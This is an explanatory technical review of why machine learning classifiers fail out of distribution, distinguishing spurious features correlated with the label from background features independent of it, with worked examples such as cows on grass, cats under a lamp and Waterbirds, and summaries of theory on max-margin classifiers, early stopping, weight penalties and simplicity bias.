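# Spurious and Background Features in the Out-of-Distribution Failure of Machine Learning Models

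## Background: how a model can pass its tests and fail on new data

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a scan, and gives it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit them, so nobody writes the labeling rule by hand. The trained program is called a *model*. Such models often do very well on examples that the developers held back for testing, but much worse on pictures from another camera or another hospital. The usual explanation is that the model relied on a property that went along with the label in the training examples but not in the new data. A second, less familiar possibility is that the property that caused the failure was unrelated to the label even in the training examples.

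### Training, features and test scores

Training needs a measure of error. A *loss function* turns each prediction into a number, small for a good prediction and large for a bad one, and the standard procedure looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). The name, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, comes from statistics. The "risk" is the average loss over the whole population of possible examples, which nobody can collect, and the "empirical risk" is the average over the n examples at hand:

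(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

ERM favours any change to the model that lowers the average loss, whichever property of the pictures produced the improvement.

Such a property is called a *feature*. Examples include the shape of an ear, the colour of the ground and the overall brightness. A neural network receives only pixel values and builds features from them during training, so developers don't have to list the features in advance. *Core* features predict the label in training and everywhere else that people will want to use the model. For cats and dogs, the shape of the muzzle is a fair example. All other features are *non-core*. Which features are core depends on what people want the model to do. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers who treat the scenery in a photograph as irrelevant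 are making a judgement about the task, which they cannot make from the pixels alone.

To test a model, developers shuffle their data, train the model on one part and score it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. The split catches memorization, because a model that has only stored its training pictures will fail on the held-back ones. But shuffling also gives both parts the same mix of cameras, places and photographers' habits. The two parts therefore come from one distribution, and a score on the held-back part is called an *in-distribution* (ID) score. Pictures from a different source, with a different mix, are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

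A high ID score is weak evidence about OOD performance, and theory offers little help. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) note in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the classical guarantees of learning theory assume training and test data share a distribution. Without that assumption or a replacement for it, no guarantee is possible. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the label for every cat changes to "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Something has to stay fixed, and in the cases that matter here the core features do, so a model that used only those would keep working.

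The drop can be large in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic changes of source, trained standard networks of the time by ERM and compared their ID and OOD scores. A detector of tumours in tissue slides reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and 70.3% on slides from a different hospital. Part of a gap like that could simply mean that the second hospital's slides are harder. For one of the other tasks, finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, Koh and colleagues controlled for difficulty. They trained a comparison model on a mixture that included the new regions, then scored both models on pictures from those regions. The comparison model got 63.3% and the ordinary one 49.6%, so the change of source itself did harm. (They also picked their datasets for having large drops,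 and describe others where the source changed and accuracy hardly suffered. A drop is common enough to worry about, but it isn't automatic.)

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates these failures with a well-known thought experiment about a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network reaches a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

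Suppose that 90% of the cows in a collection of pictures stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. A rule based on the ground alone is right for 90% of the training pictures and 90% of the held-out pictures from the same collection, so the ID test does not reveal the problem. The same rule labels every cow on a beach as a camel.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon and defined a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their smallest demonstration, they trained a network on drawings of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the drawings in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since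 the moons were smaller. Testing it on similar drawings could not show which rule it used. When they moved the objects around, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned to classify by position.

Shortcuts also occur outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for X-rays that did well on scans from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that the hospital placed in the image, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two sets of samples almost perfectly by age and hormone levels, without detecting the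 disease.

The same idea has several names, including "spurious correlation" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats these as one problem studied by separate communities. Grass, position, the metal token and the donor's age were all non-core features that helped to predict the label in training.

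### Cats and dogs under the same lamp

In another example, a developer trains a network to tell cats from dogs using photographs of a thousand cats and a thousand dogs, all taken in one room under the same indoor light. Brightness varies slightly between photographs, but in the same way for both animals, so it doesn't help predict which one is in the picture. The network gets an excellent ID score, and the developer releases it as an app. Users then try it in the garden at noon, where the light is much brighter.

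Light is a non-core feature here, just as grass was. The statistics are different, though. Grass alone gave the right answer nine times in ten, while light alone does no better than a coin toss. Can a feature like that cause a failure? It can, at least on paper. Here is a made-up rule:

score = muzzle + 2 × (brightness − 1)

A positive score means "cat". Suppose the muzzle term is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and indoor brightness stays between 0.9 and 1.1. Indoors, the light term changes the score by at most 0.2, so the app labels every animal correctly. Outdoors, where brightness is 2, the light term adds 2 to every score. The muzzle term still separates cats from dogs as well as before, but cats now score 3 and dogs score 1, so the app labels every animal a cat and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

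The closest published parallel comes from Aaronson and colleagues. They imagine a cat-and-dog network whose training pictures all happen to have a red top-left pixel, and then give it a picture in which that pixel is yellow. The rules "go by the animal" and "go by the animal, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow" fit the training data equally well, but they give opposite answers whenever the pixel is yellow. Aaronson and colleagues say that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail on such a trivial case, but that existing theorems cannot explain why it wouldn't. The example shows that a bad rule can fit the training data, but not whether real training ever produces anything like it.

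It also shows why this kind of failure is easy to overlook. A rule that combines an uninformative feature with a core feature can pass every ID test, as in the lamp and red pixel examples. Geirhos and colleagues classify a rule based on an uninformative feature as a "non-solution", meaning that it already fails on the training data, but this is true only if the rule uses that feature alone.

Whether a feature is spurious, like the grass, or background, like the lamp, depends on the dataset. If every hospital in the X-ray case had had the same share of pneumonia patients, the metal token would have carried no information about the diagnosis. Lighting, in turn, can be a spurious feature. *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, lists poor illumination at night among the difficulties of one of its datasets. Darkness may well correlate with the species label in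 such photographs, since some species come out mainly after sunset.

### Environments and groups

An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a single camera. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), the images come from twenty automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place, so the scenery varies much more between cameras than within one. Shuffling data from different environments together can destroy useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unreliable, and their training method, invariant risk minimization, tries to use such differences. The lamp example has no comparable difference, because photographs from two rooms with different bulbs would differ in brightness, but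 within each room brightness would be unrelated to whether the animal was a cat or a dog.

A *group* is a finer division, consisting of all the examples that share one label and one value of a non-core attribute. Cows on grass are one group and cows on sand another. Groups matter because high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on pictures of water or land, usually the background that matched the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a water bird on land. A standard network trained by ERM fitted every training image, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

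Developers who know the groups can give the rare ones more weight in training, and group-robustness methods do roughly this. The indoor photographs contain two groups, cats indoors and dogs indoors, with a thousand photographs of each. The training set has no photographs of the groups that will cause trouble, cats and dogs in sunlight, so there are no examples of them to reweight.

### The small network that theorists use

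The made-up rule with the light term shows what a bad outcome would look like. To find out whether training would produce one, theorists study networks small enough to analyze with algebra. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the central work on features like the lamp, uses a *two-layer ReLU network*. Each first-layer unit, or *neuron*, multiplies the inputs by its own adjustable *weights* and adds up the results. It then applies the *ReLU* function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so 1.5 stays 1.5 and −0.7 becomes 0. The second layer adds some of the neurons' outputs and subtracts the others to give a single score.

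Their loss function is the *hinge loss*. With the label written as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, the loss is 1 minus the product of label and score, or zero if that is negative. A cat with a score of 1 or more has zero loss, a cat at 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and a misclassified cat at −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. The light term in the made-up rule adds a small loss even indoors. In a slightly dim picture, it lowers a cat's score from 1 to 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.2.

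Training uses *gradient steps*. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and a step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. A weight of 0.50 with a rate of 2 and a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a fresh batch of examples. *Weight decay* adds a penalty on large weights, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. At 0.1% per step, a weight of 2 that nothing else changes falls to about 0.74 after a thousand steps.

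A model's use of the grass is easy to understand, but its use of the lamp is puzzling. A weight on the grass lowers the training loss, so gradient steps tend to increase it, although *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the mechanism in nonlinear models as not yet understood, even for basic tasks. A weight on the lamp does not lower the loss, and weight decay should shrink it. Zhang and colleagues argue that such weights can nevertheless grow alongside the weights on core features, a process they call feature contamination.

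If they are right, a model can fail on new data because of a non-core feature that is linked to the label or because of one that, like the lamp, is independent of it. Most of the well-known remedies are designed for the first case, to find a link that varies across environments or breaks down in rare groups. With the lamp there is no link to find. How do the explanation of the failure and the remedy change when the non-core feature is independent of the label?

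## Defining spurious and background features, and telling them apart

We split every input into a core part C and a non-core part N, and write Y for its label. In the photographs of cats and dogs, C is the animal's anatomy and N is the light. P stands for probabilities in the training distribution and Q for probabilities at test time. The probability of each label given the core part is the same in both, so Q(Y | C) = P(Y | C).

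N is *spurious* if N and Y are dependent in training and the dependence changes at test time. The training half of that condition is:

P(N, Y) ≠ P(N) × P(Y)

N is *background* if it is independent of C and Y jointly in training, and only the distribution of N changes at test time:

P(N, C, Y) = P(N) × P(C, Y)

Q(N, C, Y) = Q(N) × P(C, Y)

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. As *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out, "correlation" can mean any relationship between two quantities, or a particular measure of it, such as the usual coefficient for straight-line relationships. Suppose a photographer takes every cat photo at brightness 1 and every dog photo at either 0.5 or 1.5, equally often. The coefficient is zero because the cat and dog photos have the same average brightness, but brightness alone determines the label. Zhang and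 colleagues use "uncorrelated" in their title, but they assume full independence.

### The two cases in numbers

In the cow and camel example, suppose that 90% of each species stands on its usual ground in the training set, but that ground and species are uncorrelated in the test set.

| Picture | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Cow on sand | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Camel on grass | 0.05 | 0.25 |
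| Camel on sand | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The probability of a cow given grass is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 in training and 0.5 at test time. Grass is equally common in both, and only its link with the label changes.

For the cats and dogs, let the indoor light have two settings, dim and bright, and let every test picture come from the garden.

| Picture | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dim lamp | 0.25 | 0 |
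| Cat, bright lamp | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cat, sunlight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog, dim lamp | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dog, bright lamp | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dog, sunlight | 0 | 0.5 |

The probability of a cat is 0.5 under every kind of light that occurs, in training and at test time. (The table leaves out C. For the light to be a background feature, each setting must also have the same mix of anatomies, a condition that matters in some of the hard cases below.)

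Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model is a version of the lamp case with many features. Each feature has a random strength, which lies between 0 and 1 in training. The label, +1 or −1, multiplies the strengths of the core features but not those of the background features, so only the core features point in opposite directions for the two classes. At test time, the core features have the same distribution as in training, but the strengths of the background features lie between −1 and 0.

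### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Another common pair of terms sorts the changes in the data, not the features. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define *correlation shift* and *diversity shift* by comparing a training distribution p with a test distribution q. Let z be a value of the non-core features. The set S holds the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and the set T holds those that occur in both. Then:

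diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ over y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift adds up the probability of values that appear in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift adds up how much the label probabilities differ for values that appear in both. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

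When a feature has only a few values, the integrals become sums. In the cow table, grass and sand each have probability 0.5 in both training and test, and the label probabilities for each change by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the diversity shift is 0. In the lamp table, training and test share no value, so the correlation shift is 0 and the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.

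These two results suggest that "spurious" goes with correlation shift and "background" with diversity shift. Two small changes to the examples break the match.

| Training | Test | Feature | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows mostly on grass, camels mostly on sand | Half of each on grass | Spurious | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cows mostly on grass, camels mostly on sand | All on snow | Spurious | 0 | 1 |
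| Dim and bright lamp equally common | All in sunlight | Background | 0 | 1 |
| Dim and bright lamp equally common | Bright lamp in 90% of pictures | Background | 0 | 0 |

In the example of animals on snow, a network may well have learned to classify by the ground, and snow was not in its training data. The measured shift is pure diversity shift, although the model's weakness comes from a correlation in training. When the lamp is at its bright setting nine times in ten, both measures are zero because no value is new and the label probabilities haven't changed. The change in how often the lamp is bright can still lower accuracy. If an app is right 99% of the time under the dim lamp and 90% under the bright one, its accuracy falls from 94.5% to 90.9%.

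The formulas also give the same result if the training and test data are swapped, but whether a feature is "spurious" or "background" depends on which data is used for training. If we swap them in the cow table, so that the ground is independent of the species in training and linked to it at test time, the correlation shift is still 0.4, but the ground is neither spurious nor background by the definitions above.

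Ye and colleagues did include a background feature when they checked their method, which estimates the two quantities with a neural network. They used Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. When they changed only that correlation, the estimates reached 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift. They then kept the correlation fixed and added blue at an intensity that was unrelated to the digit but rose from near zero in training to near full at test time. The estimates were 0.00 for correlation shift and 0.93 for diversity shift. They also applied the method to real datasets, where it detects diversity shift but doesn't show whether the features behind it were correlated with the label in training.

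### Whether the non-core part adds anything to the core

Would a model that already knows C predict the label any better if it also knew N? Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort classification problems by the answer. They call the core features "invariant". Invariant features are *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing in any environment:

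P(Y | C, N) = P(Y | C)

They are *partially informative* if this equality fails in some environment.

Two versions of Colored MNIST show the difference. In one, the digit's shape determines the label and the colour only tends to agree with it, so the shape is fully informative. In the original version, by Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is a noisy copy of what the shape indicates, and the colour is correlated with that noisy label. The colour therefore contains information about the noise that the shape does not.

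Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the noise flips one label in four, and the colour matches the final label nine times in ten. Now take a digit whose shape indicates class 1 and whose colour indicates class 0. The probability that its label is 1 is:

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25

When a digit's shape indicates label 1 but its colour indicates the other label, the best guess on the training distribution follows the colour, so a model that ignores colour has lower training accuracy. In the noise-free version, the same digit always has label 1, so ignoring colour doesn't reduce training accuracy.

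Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets with human labels are fully informative, because people label the object and not its surroundings. They make an exception for blurred objects, which people may label using the scenery. Their view seems reasonable for clear photographs, but it is an assumption about how people labeled the pictures. They rely on this assumption when they class the wildlife photographs of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* as fully informative. The classification matters for remedies, including their variant of invariant risk minimization.

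A background feature never adds anything to C. This follows directly from its definition:

P(Y | C, N) = P(N) P(C, Y) / (P(N) P(C)) = P(Y | C)

It holds even if a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, because "fully informative" means only that the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once C is known.

The converse fails, because a feature can add nothing and still be spurious. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, C is a fair coin flip, Y equals C, and N agrees with C more than half the time. N is correlated with the label but adds no information about it once C is known. A model may still use N. For example, the rule "answer 1 if 2C + N − 1.5 is positive" is right for all four combinations of C and N, and so is any similar rule that gives C more weight than N. If N could take the value 3 at test time, the rule would wrongly answer 1 when C is 0. A superfluous spurious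 feature can therefore cause errors in the same way as the light term in the cat-and-dog rule.

Some definitions of "spurious" implicitly depend on this distinction. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if it is much more probable given the label and the core features than given the core features alone. But if the core features determine the label, the label adds no information to them, so the two probabilities are always equal and the definition, taken literally, excludes the correlation between cows and grass.

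### Hard cases

A feature that is constant in training is independent of everything, so it counts as a background feature. Aaronson and colleagues' red top-left pixel is one example. This classification is not very informative, though, because training data in which the pixel never varies can't show whether it would have gone with the label if it had varied. Some papers exclude constant features. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *unseen data shift* when an attribute takes new values at test time, but requires at least two values in training so that a model has some chance of learning to ignore the attribute. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every background feature varies appreciably in training, so their theorems don't cover the red pixel.

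A feature can be independent of Y but not of C. Suppose the cats have muzzles of 1 or 2 cm, the dogs have muzzles of 4 or 8 cm, and the photographer uses a bright lamp for the shorter-muzzled animals of each species and a dim lamp for the rest. Half the cats and half the dogs get the bright lamp, so the lamp alone does not help predict the species, and it adds nothing to an exact measurement of the muzzle. But the lamp does help if the pictures are a little blurred and a muzzle looks about 3 cm long. Under the bright lamp, the animal could be a 1 cm cat or a 4 cm dog, so it is probably a dog. Under the dim lamp, it could be a 2 cm cat or an 8 cm dog, so it is probably a cat. A model that learned this would make mistakes once the photographer used the lamps differently. The lamp is neither spurious nor background by the definitions above, although it would do harm in much the same way as a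 spurious feature. This is one reason to require independence from C as well as from Y.

The other reason is that features can be informative only in combination. Consider a staircase light Y with a switch at each end, C and N, that is on when exactly one switch is up (an *exclusive or*). If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, neither position alone helps to predict Y, but the two together determine it. N is then independent of C and of Y, but not of the pair (C, Y), so testing N against the label alone would lead us to misclassify it as background. If the relation holds everywhere, N belongs in the core, as in an example from Ahuja and colleagues where two invariant features are each uninformative alone but predict the label together. If the relation holds only in training, N is better treated as spurious, even though it is independent of Y.

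Yang and colleagues overlook this possibility when they infer that an attribute independent of the label, which they call "benign", must also be independent of the label once the core features are known. The inference fails for the staircase switches, because C and Y together determine N exactly.

A feature can also match the label by chance, because the definitions concern distributions but a learner only has a sample. Suppose a developer has 20 photographs and checks 1,000 yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. Each feature has about a 0.6% probability of agreeing with the label in at least 16 of the 20 photographs, so around six of the thousand will do so. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* lists sampling error as one source of spurious correlation, with the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a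 new sample. Under the definitions above, however, all thousand features are background features, because they are independent of the label in the distribution that produced the photographs. More photographs from the same source remove a chance correlation (with 2,000 photographs, agreement typically differs from 50% by only about one percentage point), but they do not weaken the link between cows and grass.

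Finally, an independent feature may have a rare value. Suppose that 1% of the indoor photographs, cats and dogs alike, come from a nearly dark room, and that half the pictures at test time are dark. Darkness is a background feature, and both of Ye and colleagues' measures are zero because dark pictures occur in both the training and test data. Wiles and colleagues call this *low-data drift*, and treat unseen values as its extreme case. Yang and colleagues call it *attribute imbalance*. Darkness doesn't change what the anatomy implies about the label, so it wouldn't hinder an ideal classifier, but a real one has only 20 dark pictures among 2,000 to learn from. With so few, darkness can easily seem to go with one species by chance, since 20 coin tosses split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

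### What other authors call these features

Papers use these terms so differently that a reader has to check the assumptions each time. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) call a feature "spurious" when it is independent of the label, which makes it a background feature in the sense defined above. In their experiments, the feature is a border of random noise around a picture, and they study how a model can memorize which noise came with which label.

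Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the term "environmental" for features that depend on the label in a way that differs between environments. Most researchers would call these features spurious, but they deliberately avoid the word. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, so a feature's correlation with the label is not spurious if the label causes the feature.

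Few machine learning researchers use the causal meaning. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found 12 that used it. The most common idea, in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it does not generalize to new data. Relevance to the task was a criterion in 104 papers (a paper could count in more than one category). Neither idea settles whether the feature was linked to the label in training, because an irrelevant feature with no such link can also make a model fail to generalize.

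A single definition can even seem to describe both kinds of feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which sounds like the lamp. It then explains that a model will rely on the attribute when the attribute correlates strongly with the label, which fits the grass. "Non-predictive" there seems to mean something like "not a proper reason for the label".

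The term "diversity shift" is also applied to core features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses it for any region of the input space that is missing from training. In the paper's illustration, the quantity to predict depends on both inputs, so all the novelty is in core features.

The word "background" causes the most confusion, because in work on images it usually means scenery. In Waterbirds, for example, the scenery is a spurious feature because it matches the type of bird in most training pictures. Zhang and colleagues call all features that are not core "background features" and separately assume that they are independent of the label. They add that their results extend to settings where some background features are spuriously correlated with the label.

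## The standard explanation: why models rely on spurious features

In the simplest version of the explanation, training works exactly as intended. The argument has four steps:

1. In training, the non-core feature N contains information about the label that C does not, so P(Y | C, N) ≠ P(Y | C).
2. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM comes close to the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training distribution.
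3. That predictor uses all the information available, including N.
4. At test time the link between N and Y changes, and the predictor's use of N causes errors.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, illustrate this with two noisy features. Suppose the core feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature equals the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best rule weights each feature by one over the variance of its noise:

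score = core + ¼ × spurious

This rule is right 86.8% of the time in training, compared with 84.1% for a rule that uses only the core feature. If the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses at test time, the first rule's accuracy falls to 74.9%, while the core-only rule's accuracy stays at 84.1%.

The whole explanation depends on step 1, which fails if the core feature has no noise. Yet networks also rely on spurious features when the core features are enough to predict the label, as in Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines it.

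### When the core feature is enough

Nagarajan and colleagues studied this harder case using only tasks that meet five conditions. The core features determine the label, and their distribution never changes. Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. The spurious feature has only two values in training and is represented separately from the core features in the input. ERM can fail for other reasons if any of these conditions is broken, so a failure that occurs when all five hold needs a more basic explanation.

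Their theory is about linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Many sets of weights may classify every training example correctly, and the training procedure determines which set the developer gets. Gradient descent on the *logistic loss*, a smooth relative of the hinge loss that never quite reaches zero, tends towards the *max-margin classifier* if it runs forever. This is the classifier whose weights have the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of their squares) among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

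It seems the max-margin classifier should ignore the grass. Let the animal's shape be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let the ground be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A weight of 1 on shape and 0 on ground gives all four groups a score of 1 on the correct side, with a norm of 1. Adding a weight of 0.2 on ground would lower the score of a cow on sand by 0.2. The weight on shape would then have to rise to 1.2 to bring that score back to 1, which would increase the norm to about 1.22. This is true however rare cows on sand are, because one example imposes the same requirement as a thousand.

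Real pictures are not all equally easy, though, and this changes the result. Suppose that one animal in a hundred is half hidden, so that its shape feature is only ±1, while for the others it is ±4. Let the ground be ±2. Of 1,000 training pictures, 980 show the animal on its usual ground and 20 on the other. About ten pictures will show a half-hidden animal, and there is an 82% chance that none of these is among the 20. In that case the weights must satisfy two conditions:

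half hidden, usual ground: 1 × shape weight + 2 × ground weight ≥ 1

fully visible, other ground: 4 × shape weight − 2 × ground weight ≥ 1

Weights of 1 on the animal and 0 on the ground satisfy both conditions, with a norm of 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.3 also satisfy them, with a norm of only 0.5, the smallest possible. The ground helps the classifier with the hard pictures, and the few exceptions are easy enough to be classified correctly anyway. At test time, a half-hidden cow on sand scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

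Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a *geometric skew*. They measure it by comparing two norms: the smallest that classifies the minority pictures using core features alone, and the smallest that does the same for the whole training set. Let κ be the first divided by the second. If the spurious feature is ±1, and leaving out some small correction terms, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies:

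1 − 2√κ ≤ weight ≤ 1/κ − 1

When κ is 0.01, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.8. Reversing that feature then changes a score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify a picture that scored 1. When κ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The argument holds only if κ is small when the minority is small. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the norm grew with the number of training examples. They haven't proved that it must, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. They also trained a max-margin classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added two-valued feature. The more strongly that feature correlated with the label in training, the lower the accuracy when they reversed the correlation.

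### When training stops early

Nobody trains a model forever, and stopping creates another problem. Return to the four groups with shape ±1 and ground ±1, where the max-margin classifier ignores the ground. Let p be the proportion of training pictures that show the animal on its usual ground. For a loss of e^(−label × score), Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training equations exactly. Starting from zero, the weights after training time t are:

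shape weight + ground weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

shape weight − ground weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The next table gives the ground weight as a fraction of the shape weight.

| p | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

At the start, every picture has the same loss. Pictures with the usual ground raise the ground weight and the others lower it, so the net change is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Later, when the shape weight is large enough to classify every picture correctly, the losses and gradients are tiny. In this example the ground weight never comes back down, and its share falls only because the shape weight keeps growing logarithmically.

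Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew* and designed an experiment to separate it from the geometric one. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They then made a second training set by duplicating the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact duplicates cannot change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

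### A preference for small weights

The geometric argument works because using two features can require smaller weights than using one. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find a similar effect in models that predict a number and carry a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. A two-feature version is easy to solve. Suppose the core and spurious features both have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the target equals the core feature, and the strength of the penalty is λ. With unlimited data, the spurious feature gets this weight:

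rλ / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the spurious feature gets a weight of 0.25 and the core feature gets 0.53. Without the penalty, the spurious feature gets no weight. The penalty favours splitting weight between the two features because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0².

Bombari and Mondelli prove results for many features and a limited number of examples. To measure reliance on, for example, the blue background of a boat picture, they replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck and compute how much the model's output still varies with the original label. Without a penalty, and with more examples than inputs, this measure is zero on average. But under some further assumptions, the penalty that gives the best ID test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for ID performance will therefore choose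 a model that relies on the background.

Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily make a model rely less on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli also show that very wide networks in which only the last layer is trained behave like penalized linear regression, even when the developer sets no penalty. In their experiments with ordinary two-layer networks, reliance on the spurious feature remained substantial with almost no penalty.

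### Features that are easier to use

Models rely more on some spurious features than on others equally correlated with the label. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, the upper bound on this reliance rises with the spurious feature's variance along its most variable direction. A plain blue background has most of its variance in a few directions because its pixels change together. When Bombari and Mondelli processed CIFAR-10 backgrounds to spread the variance more evenly across directions, the model relied on them less.

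Researchers often attribute such preferences to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of models to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even when both predict the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

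Researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a correlated shortcut feature that was right no more often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its values by a larger number. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut in these data, so they defined *shortcut bias* as a model's reliance on it minus the ideal classifier's. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With the shortcut's values magnified 64 times, the networks were biased towards it even when it was right only 85% of the time.

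Linear models showed almost none of this bias. A single hidden layer with ReLU or another common non-linear function was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let μ be the average value of a feature in the positive class (its average in the negative class is −μ), and let a be the factor that multiplies the feature in the input. To leading order, a ReLU network's sensitivity to feature 1 minus its sensitivity to feature 2 is proportional to:

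(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ × (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)

The same measure gives a difference of exactly zero for a linear network. The formula predicts that the ReLU network relies more on the feature with the larger product aμ. In the paper's data, a predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's a is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation uses several approximations, including a simplified form of the ReLU, so the exact threshold matters less than the trade-off between a and μ.

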